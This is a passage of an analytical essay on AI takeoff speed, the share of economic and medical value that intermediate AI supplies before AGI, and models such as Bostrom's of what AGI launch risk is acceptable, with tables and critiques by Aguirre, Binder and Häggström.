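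One such thing is generation time, the time it takes to complete the loop once. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless generation time rapidly approaches zero. Companies still have to train, test and deploy each new model. But growth can be faster than exponential without an explosion, because each generation may bring a larger improvement than the one before.

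In the invented case, the tenth doubling takes only about a month. If each doubling needs a new model and a new model takes at least three months, AGI arrives after 42 months instead of 36. This three-month minimum adds little to the intermediate phase, although it rules out the explosion. An eight-month minimum would matter more, because the phase would then last nearly seven years.

The date of an explosion would be uncertain even if researchers knew the strength of the loop. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements as arriving at random, at a rate that rises with AI's capability. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the paper's formulas and illustrative parameters give an average of 19 months until the explosion, with a standard deviation of 7 months. As the explosion approaches,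 the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. Any fixed delay in putting improvements to use prevents an explosion in this model, which agrees with Ord's result.

### Davidson's forecast from 2023

Davidson's takeoff model was an early attempt to include such feedback in a forecast. It ranks AI systems by the computing used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI needs about 10,000 times as much of this adjusted computing as training AI that can readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. In the model, rising investment and AI's own research determine how quickly developers achieve that increase.

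Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 25 per cent chance that the step from 20 per cent of tasks to all of them takes less than a year, about a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than three years, and about an 80 per cent chance that it takes less than ten. In the running example, a three-year phase supplies about 2 per cent of the fifty-year gain and a ten-year phase about 8 per cent. So even on a forecast that many people called gradual, intermediate systems would probably supply little of the total gain.

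These probabilities are now mainly of historical interest because the central scenario had AGI arriving around 2043 and investors recognising AI's potential around 2034, but the investment boom came roughly a decade earlier. Davidson also said his estimates depended on how hard AGI is to train. If it needed 100,000 times less computing than he assumed, he put the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year at about 40 per cent.

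His separate estimate for deployment is still a useful warning. He guessed that AI would take about three years to become able to do all cognitive tasks, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20 per cent of them to doing more than 95 per cent. If AI takes three times as long to spread as to improve, AGI will arrive before people have received most of the benefits intermediate systems could offer.

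### Value and risk through an earlier AGI

An intermediate system can add value by bringing AGI sooner, as well as through its direct benefits. Suppose an AI tutor and an AI programmer each raise living standards from 1 to 5, but the programmer also brings AGI forward by a year. In the example, that adds another 3.0, almost as much as two years of the programmer's direct benefits. If the intermediate phase lasted only a year, most of the programmer's value would come from ending it sooner.

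AI companies already use their models this way. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. They point out that this figure doesn't measure how much useful research the agents do. But judging such agents only by what customers pay for them would leave out their effect on AI research, which may be their largest.

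The extra value becomes a loss if AGI does harm, or if its early arrival leaves too little time to prepare. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful AI. They would also widen the gap in ability between a leading company and a rival a few months behind.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) predicts that AI research will compress a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then have to make decisions in quick succession about new weapons, the ownership of resources in space and the rights of digital beings, and many of those decisions would be hard to reverse. An intermediate system that speeds up AI research without speeding up these decisions could do more harm than good, even if everyone who uses it benefits.

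### What forecasters expect now

In November 2026, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce, before 2029, AI more competent than any human expert. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil put it at around 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated during 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

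They disagree mainly about the software loop. Erdil doubts that AI with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data could improve its own research enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give that a high probability in the next three years. Tadepalli's wide range of results partly supports his caution but doesn't justify ruling out such rapid progress.

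If intermediate AI raised living standards to 5 now, its direct share would be about 1 per cent with AGI arriving after two years and about 12 per cent with AGI arriving in 2040. Both figures are too high, because existing AI has so far raised living standards to far less than 5.

Someone unsure which forecast is right should weight each by its probability rather than use only the more likely one. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive after two years or after twenty. If intermediate systems provide 3.2 units of direct benefit in the first case and 32.2 in the second, the twenty-year case accounts for about nine tenths of their expected direct benefit.

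Knowing when AGI will arrive also doesn't tell us how quickly it will change the physical world. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) places a slow takeoff between two extremes, one with centuries of technical progress within months and the other with hardly any acceleration. In a slow takeoff, the feedback loop driving progress also needs robots, factories and chips, so physical technology would speed up before AI fully automates science. The world would still become unrecognisable within years.

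She suspects that the people who predict the earliest dates for AGI often mean a weaker kind of AI. If so, what they call AGI is an intermediate system by the definition used here, and the intermediate phase will continue after they announce AGI.

Many economists expect much less. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, but think growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year is a more reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth requires several things at once:

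- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy too much value.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

At 4.7 per cent a year, output doubles in 15 years and takes a century to multiply by 100. If growth stays near that rate after AGI arrives, the hundredfold increase in the example would come long after the fifty years end, and both intermediate systems and AGI would deliver much less within that time.

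InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a survey in which economists expected large advances in AI, but their median forecast for economic growth was only 2.5 per cent a year through 2030.

Discussion has done little to bring the two sides together. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. At the start, the median superforecaster gave a 5 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25 per cent. After the two groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for understanding the other side, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 per cent and the experts' stayed at 25 per cent. A later group of 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each on the dispute and did not converge either.

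Asterisk concludes that the arguments are weak, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. That is a good reason to try several durations in any estimate instead of treating one side's date as known.

### Smooth progress with a sudden effect

AI can improve smoothly while nearly all the economic gain comes after AGI. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2029, after three years in which output grows by 3, 4 and then 5 per cent, raising living standards from 1 to 1.12. If AGI then raises them to 100 at once, intermediate systems account for about a thousandth of the fifty-year gain, even if we credit them with all the growth in those three years. If people had been able to use these systems fully from the start, the share would have been about 2 per cent.

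By Christiano's criterion this is a fast takeoff, because output never doubled over four years before it doubled in one. A four-year doubling would be faster than any of Anthropic's three scenarios for economic growth, which Leam (2026) lists in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*. Output takes almost five years to double in the highest, "extreme" scenario, at 15.4 per cent growth a year, and about thirteen years in the "substantial" scenario, at 5.4 per cent.

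People may capture little value from intermediate systems partly because AI is improving so quickly. A firm that needs eighteen months to reorganise around a model has little reason to begin if a much better one will arrive in six. AI companies may also use their computers for research instead of serving customers. Sarma and colleagues point out that progress could accelerate inside laboratories before much of the economy uses the results, in which case outsiders might not see the acceleration or its benefits until late.

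The same obstacles could delay AGI's benefits, but Davidson gave a reason to think the delay would be shorter. Partial automation is awkward because the tasks in a job depend on one another, so a firm has to redesign the work to let AI do a fifth of it. An AI that can do the whole job could replace an employee with less redesign. This would make AGI's effect sudden even if the last improvement in ability that produced it was small.

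Moll and Imas reject the comparison of AGI to adding millions of workers to the economy. If they are right, AGI may arrive without any year in which output doubles, which would not be a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure. AGI would deliver little in its first years, as intermediate systems would have before it. Better intermediate systems, and wider use of existing ones, could still supply much of the gain people had expected from AGI.

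## Using the estimate to decide whether and when to build AGI

The less AGI would add, the less risk is worth taking to get it. Suppose a launch either raises living standards from 5 to 100 or causes a disaster that takes them to 0. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the expected result is 100 × (1 − *p*), which beats staying at 5 as long as *p* is below 95 per cent. The general rule is:

*highest acceptable risk = remaining value / value of the world with AGI*

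If intermediate AI has already raised living standards to 50, the limit on acceptable risk falls to 50 per cent, and at 90 it falls to 10 per cent. Useful intermediate AI therefore lowers the acceptable risk even if it doesn't change how dangerous AGI is.

In these limits, death counts only as a loss of income. Suppose instead that death is worth 0, a year of life at today's living standard is worth 5 units, and extra income adds to that on the scales used earlier. On the logarithmic scale, a year is then worth 6.6 units at 5 times today's living standard and 9.6 at 100 times, so the limit is 31 per cent.

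| Curvature | Acceptable risk if the baseline is 1 | Acceptable risk if the baseline is 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| η = 0 (linear) | 95% | 91% |
| η = 1 (logarithmic) | 48% | 31% |
| η = 2 | 17% | 3% |

With η = 2, intermediate AI cuts the acceptable risk from 17 per cent to 3 per cent. Anyone who would accept a large risk for AGI must therefore either value extra income almost linearly or expect AGI to bring something that keeps its value as people get richer, such as a much longer life.

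### Bostrom's threshold

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. His simplest calculation makes four assumptions:

- Only people who already exist count.
- Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. World life expectancy is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.
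- With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. That gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years.
- If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once.

If the chance of annihilation is *x*, launching immediately raises life expectancy when:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*, or *x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%*

The 97 per cent risk is the break-even point between launching now and never launching. Just below it, people would accept near-certain death for almost no gain in life expectancy. At a risk of 50 per cent, they could expect 700 more years on average, but each person would either die at once or have about 1,400 years ahead.

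Bostrom allows for better lives as well as longer ones. If a year after AGI is worth twice as much as a year now, the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent. The threshold is much lower if AGI is bad at treating ageing. If AGI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if each year after AGI were also worth twice as much.

Intermediate AI could raise the 40-year baseline. Suppose, as an illustration, that medicine developed without AGI raised remaining life expectancy to 400 years. The threshold would then fall to 71 per cent, and at 1,000 years it would be 29 per cent. More ordinary progress barely affects it, since a baseline of 60 years lowers it only to 96 per cent. A modest gain would matter more if AGI itself raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years. Medicine that raised the baseline from 40 years to 50 would then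 halve the threshold, from 33 per cent to 17.

### When waiting makes AGI safer

Few decision-makers face a choice between now and never. They can usually wait while researchers make AGI safer, although some people will die in the meantime. Bostrom models this with a yearly death rate *m₀* before AGI (1/40), a rate *m₁* after it (1/1,400), and a rate *r* at which safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the danger by more than it costs in deaths. The two balance when the risk has fallen to:

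*launch risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and the launch risk is 18.6 per cent. The best wait is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent.

Putting longer baselines into the same formula gives these results, again as an illustration:

| Remaining life expectancy without AGI | Highest risk if the choice is now or never | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
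| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 years | 97% | 18.6% | 9 years |
| 60 years | 96% | 13.1% | 13 years |
| 100 years | 93% | 8.0% | 17 years |
| 400 years | 71% | 1.7% | 32 years |
| 1,000 years | 29% | 0.3% | 50 years |

If people can delay launching AGI, improvements in medicine matter far more than the 97 per cent threshold suggests. Raising the baseline from 40 years to 100 hardly changes the now-or-never limit, but it more than halves the risk at which people should launch. Someone who expects to live another 400 years loses very little by waiting 32 years for a much safer AGI.

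People should wait longest when safety research is slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes only 0.1 per cent of it a year, they should launch at once, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If research removes 90 per cent of it a year, they should wait less than two years.

The calculations so far count every future year equally. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, people care less about later years, including the centuries AGI might add, and the launch risk falls from 18.6 per cent to 15.1 per cent. A better quality of life after AGI raises the launch risk, to 24.7 per cent if life is twice as good and to 32.4 per cent if it is ten times as good.

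The acceptable launch risk can't rise much further. Even if life after AGI were infinitely good, nobody should launch at a risk above 34 per cent on these assumptions, because waiting would improve the odds of reaching that life by more than enough to offset death and discounting. A huge remaining value is therefore a reason to make AGI safe, but a reason to hurry only up to a point. If intermediate AI made life five times as good and so reduced AGI's advantage from tenfold to twofold, the acceptable launch risk would fall from 32.4 per cent to 24.7. The fall is modest because AGI would still extend life so much.

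### How much a very long life is worth

A life of 1,400 years may not be worth 35 times as much as one of 40. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore gives life-years diminishing value, with a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure in health economics. He also tries 0.15 and 0.35. In the now-or-never case, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 per cent to 93. When waiting is possible, it lengthens the best wait. For example, the wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4 if the risk starts at 50 per cent, research removes 10 per cent of it each year, life is twice as good after AGI and the discount rate is 3 per cent.

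These curvatures are much smaller than the 1 or 2 that economists commonly use for income. With a curvature of 0.26, a person would refuse to toss the coin for twice as many years but accept it for slightly more than two and a half times as many. But many people with 40 good years left would surely refuse to toss it for 105. Nobody has observed people choosing between ordinary and thousand-year lives, so applying the estimates to such lives is a guess. The threshold would fall to 50 per cent at a curvature of about 0.8.

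Bostrom describes a stronger version of diminishing value, the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. If that is right, intermediate AI could provide most of the medical benefit by helping more people reach seventy, and AGI would have to contribute by making lives better. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health.

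### Medicine that arrives before AGI

Bostrom doubts that nearly general AI would reduce death rates quickly, because most people die of age-related and other medical conditions, and new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach the whole world. He thinks a sudden change in death rates shortly before AGI would more likely be for the worse, since the same systems could help people make biological weapons, build swarms of armed drones or start a major war.

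He accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait for AGI, and that it might come from intermediate AI, from a specialised use of AGI without full deployment, or from research without AI. People wouldn't need to have the treatment yet. If they were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would expose them to about as much risk of death as a ten-year wait does now.

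Bostrom separates the time before AGI becomes possible from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 per cent a year for the next year, so a pause of 1.3 years removes nearly half of the risk. After that, risk falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and then by 2 per cent a year.

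*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best length of pause for several combinations of risk and death rate. These are the results if AGI is possible immediately and safety progress in the five middle years is 5 per cent a year:

| Risk at the start of the pause | Today's death rate, 3% discount | Death rate doubles, 3% discount | Death rate falls to 1/1,400, 3% discount | Death rate falls to 1/1,400, 1.5% discount |
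| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

Bostrom describes the effect of better medicine at a 3 per cent discount rate as limited, which is accurate when the risks are low. A year's delay reduces the future benefit by about 5.5 per cent, 2.5 points because people die and 3 because they care less about later years. Ending nearly all deaths removes only 2.4 points of that loss. Safety progress is also fastest early on, which leaves less to gain from a long pause. At a 1.5 per cent discount rate, death accounts for most of the loss from waiting, so better medicine has a larger effect, though part of the difference between the last two columns probably comes from the lower discount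 rate.

The table shows what people should do if such medicine arrives. Bostrom gives no probability that it will, and he assumes in his main results that it won't. Someone who thinks it is fairly likely to arrive within 20 or 30 years should therefore give those results less weight, even if they accept everything else in the model.

Bostrom summarises his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. If safety research is most productive with a finished AGI, prolonging the intermediate phase is an inefficient way to reduce risk. But the advice only works if somebody can pause. Bostrom says the leading developer's advantage is only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. A developer that would lose the race by pausing, or a government that expects its developer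 to lose that way, has reason not to reach AGI early if it couldn't stop there.

Tests could also make a fixed date unnecessary. Bostrom adds tests that an AGI fails with a probability equal to its risk, so an AGI with a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes nine times out of ten. In one scenario, responding to the results lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the risk at launch from 20 per cent to 17. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. People do better on average in both scenarios because they launch early when the tests go well and wait when they don't.

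### Stopping at narrower tools

Others would not build AGI until someone can guarantee its safety, and would get the benefits from narrower tools in the meantime. In Keep The Future Human, Anthony Aguirre would not allow systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He would allow even some that combine two of these properties, with great care, as well as systems that are narrow, passive or of limited ability. AlphaGo, for example, is a superhuman tool that can only play Go. A system that answers questions on every subject but takes no action of its own could also be a tool.

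Aguirre claims that such tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI. He argues that nuclear physics doesn't need an artificial physicist because it already has human ones. Biologists, chemists and medical researchers could use better tools to speed up their own work. For larger jobs, he would combine several AI systems and ordinary programs into one system that people can monitor, with no single part close to AGI.

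He admits that cures for disease and very long lives would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks the choice is lopsided, because people who wait can still build AGI later, whereas people who rush may lose everything. He adds that almost everyone would still get the benefits, but that depends heavily on the length of the wait. At Bostrom's figure for daily deaths, about 620 million people would die over ten years, roughly one in thirteen of those now alive. Over fifty years, most of today's adults would die.

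Tools can greatly reduce the case for taking a risk on AGI even if their benefits take decades to arrive. If tools eventually gave people the same 1,400-year life expectancy as a successful AGI launched today, but 30 years later, 47 per cent of people would live to benefit, assuming today's death rate until then. Average life expectancy without AGI would be 682 years instead of 40, and the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97 per cent to 51 per cent. The threshold would be 21 per cent with a 10-year delay and 69 per cent with a 50-year delay. If tools had only an even chance of succeeding after 30 years, the threshold would be 74 per cent.

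A common objection is that tools can't get that far because, without general AI, people wouldn't know which questions to ask or which specialised systems to build. Supporters of narrow AI answer that an AGI no more intelligent than a person would, by definition, be no better at finding the right questions. A superintelligence might be better, but it would also be more dangerous. This answer is only partly convincing, because millions of AGIs could examine far more questions than the available researchers can, even if none was unusually clever.

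Combining the parts is also difficult. If people have to check results, choose the next experiment and pass work between systems, those tasks become bottlenecks. In the earlier example of research with machines ten times better, tools that did nine tenths of the human tasks would provide more than half of the possible speed. That is a large gain without AGI, but well short of almost all of it. If AI systems do the coordinating instead, the combination may itself be an AGI, like Drexler's pool of services, and the case for its safety would depend on how well people could control it as a whole.

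Using tools instead of AGI should lose the least where the slow steps are physical, as in drug trials. Tools therefore have a reasonable chance of matching AGI on much of the promised benefit to health, although a treatment that stopped ageing might need a theoretical breakthrough that no collection of tools would find.

### Future generations and the people taking the risk

Bostrom's calculation counts only existing people, which is its most consequential assumption. Extinction would also deprive everyone who might have lived later, but the model gives that loss no weight. A 50 per cent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of half the population count equally in the model, since both leave existing people with the same average life expectancy. Yet in the second case the survivors could rebuild and have descendants. The model also leaves out judgements about how people may act,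 such as the view that deliberately killing half of humanity is worse than accepting a risk.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers the survival of humanity instead. The calculation is almost the same as in Bostrom's basic model, except that the yearly risk of extinction from other threats replaces the yearly death rate. The paper assumes that superintelligence, once safely deployed, would protect people against those threats. If they have a 0.1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each year and safety research removes 10 per cent of AGI's risk each year, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it launches AGI when the risk has fallen to about 1 per cent, compared with 18.6 per cent in Bostrom's basic model.

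On Binder's approach, a cure for ageing doesn't affect the best date for AGI, because it doesn't protect humanity from extinction. Intermediate AI affects the date by raising or lowering the risk of extinction. If it raised the yearly risk from 0.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the acceptable risk from launching AGI would rise to nearly 5 per cent. If it reduced the yearly risk, the acceptable launch risk would fall.

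Bostrom says he has set this perspective aside for later work. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse the focus on existing people as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. A critic replied that earlier generations using the same reasoning would have risked everything on slim chances of immortality. Others disputed how much people care about distant descendants. One side cited falling birth rates and a survey in which most people didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad, while the other cited climate and nuclear waste policies with horizons of decades or centuries. Both sides could be right, since a person may put their own family first and still refuse to risk the end of humanity for a longer life.

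The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's model focuses on existing people and mostly counts their well-being, not what they want. Häggström expects that if you offered an average person a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, they would think you had lost your mind. He considers it paternalistic to take that risk on people's behalf based on a calculation that they would benefit. He would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

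Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which he spreads the bold claim that the world should hurry towards superintelligence and, when challenged, retreats to the modest claim that hurrying would be best if only existing people's well-being counted. Bostrom does say in the paper that it supports no particular policy by itself. Answering similar criticism from someone else, he accepted that people would probably quote it misleadingly, and compared the analysis to advice that a patient uses in deciding about surgery. The comparison is a good defence of making the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point about consent, because a patient can refuse surgery, while most people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence.

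Even people who accept the model have conflicting interests. If we put different life expectancies into Bostrom's waiting formula, a person with 10 years left to live would launch at a risk of 48 per cent, while one with 60 years left would wait until the risk fell to 13 per cent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. He expects concern for relatives to make little overall difference, since people love both their parents and their grandchildren.

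The result of a vote on whether to build AGI would also depend on what voters were told to expect without it. Many might accept a substantial risk if the alternative were death at about eighty, but far less if they knew that existing research had a good chance of giving them another fifty healthy years. Informed consent therefore requires an honest estimate of what medicine and intermediate AI could do without AGI, as well as of the danger AGI poses.

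Bostrom's calculation also treats immediate death as the worst possible result. If a failed AGI could instead leave people in lasting misery bad enough to cancel out 1,400 good years, the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97 to 49 per cent, even with no change in the chance of failure.

### When intermediate systems change the risk

These thresholds have to be compared with the actual risk of disaster, which intermediate systems can change. Suppose those systems raise living standards to 50, AGI would raise them to 100, and launching AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster that reduces them to 0. Launching then has an expected value of 60, which is 10 more than not launching. If work with intermediate systems has halved the risk to 20 per cent, the expected gain rises to 30. If they have instead raised the risk to 60 per cent, launching has an expected loss of 10. The case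 for building AGI therefore depends on how intermediate systems change the risk as well as how much they improve living standards.

Intermediate systems can reduce the risk by helping researchers find flaws, improve tests and build defences. Aguirre hopes that AI will help write mathematical proofs that a system has certain properties, such as a working off-switch. People can already do this for short programs, and he wants governments to fund the much harder work of extending it to AI. He also proposes using AI to rewrite vulnerable software to make it secure, which would leave a hostile AGI with fewer ways to do damage.

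But his answer to whether people can manage the tools themselves is "maybe". A powerful tool could give a criminal the skills of a loyal team of chemists, and if a company publishes the model, users can remove its safeguards. Other tools could impersonate people on a large scale, manipulate them or put many of them out of work. A society that has lost trust in its institutions may be worse at deciding whether AGI is safe, even if its safety research is good. This would be a harm from intermediate AI even if none of the tools caused a disaster.

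A pause can also change the risk in unintended ways. Bostrom warns that if AI development stops while chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could advance explosively once development resumes, leaving people less time to learn from weaker systems. He also worries that a pause with an exemption for national security would move development into secret military projects, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. A government considering a pause therefore has to estimate both how long it would last and which AI systems people would still be building and using during it.
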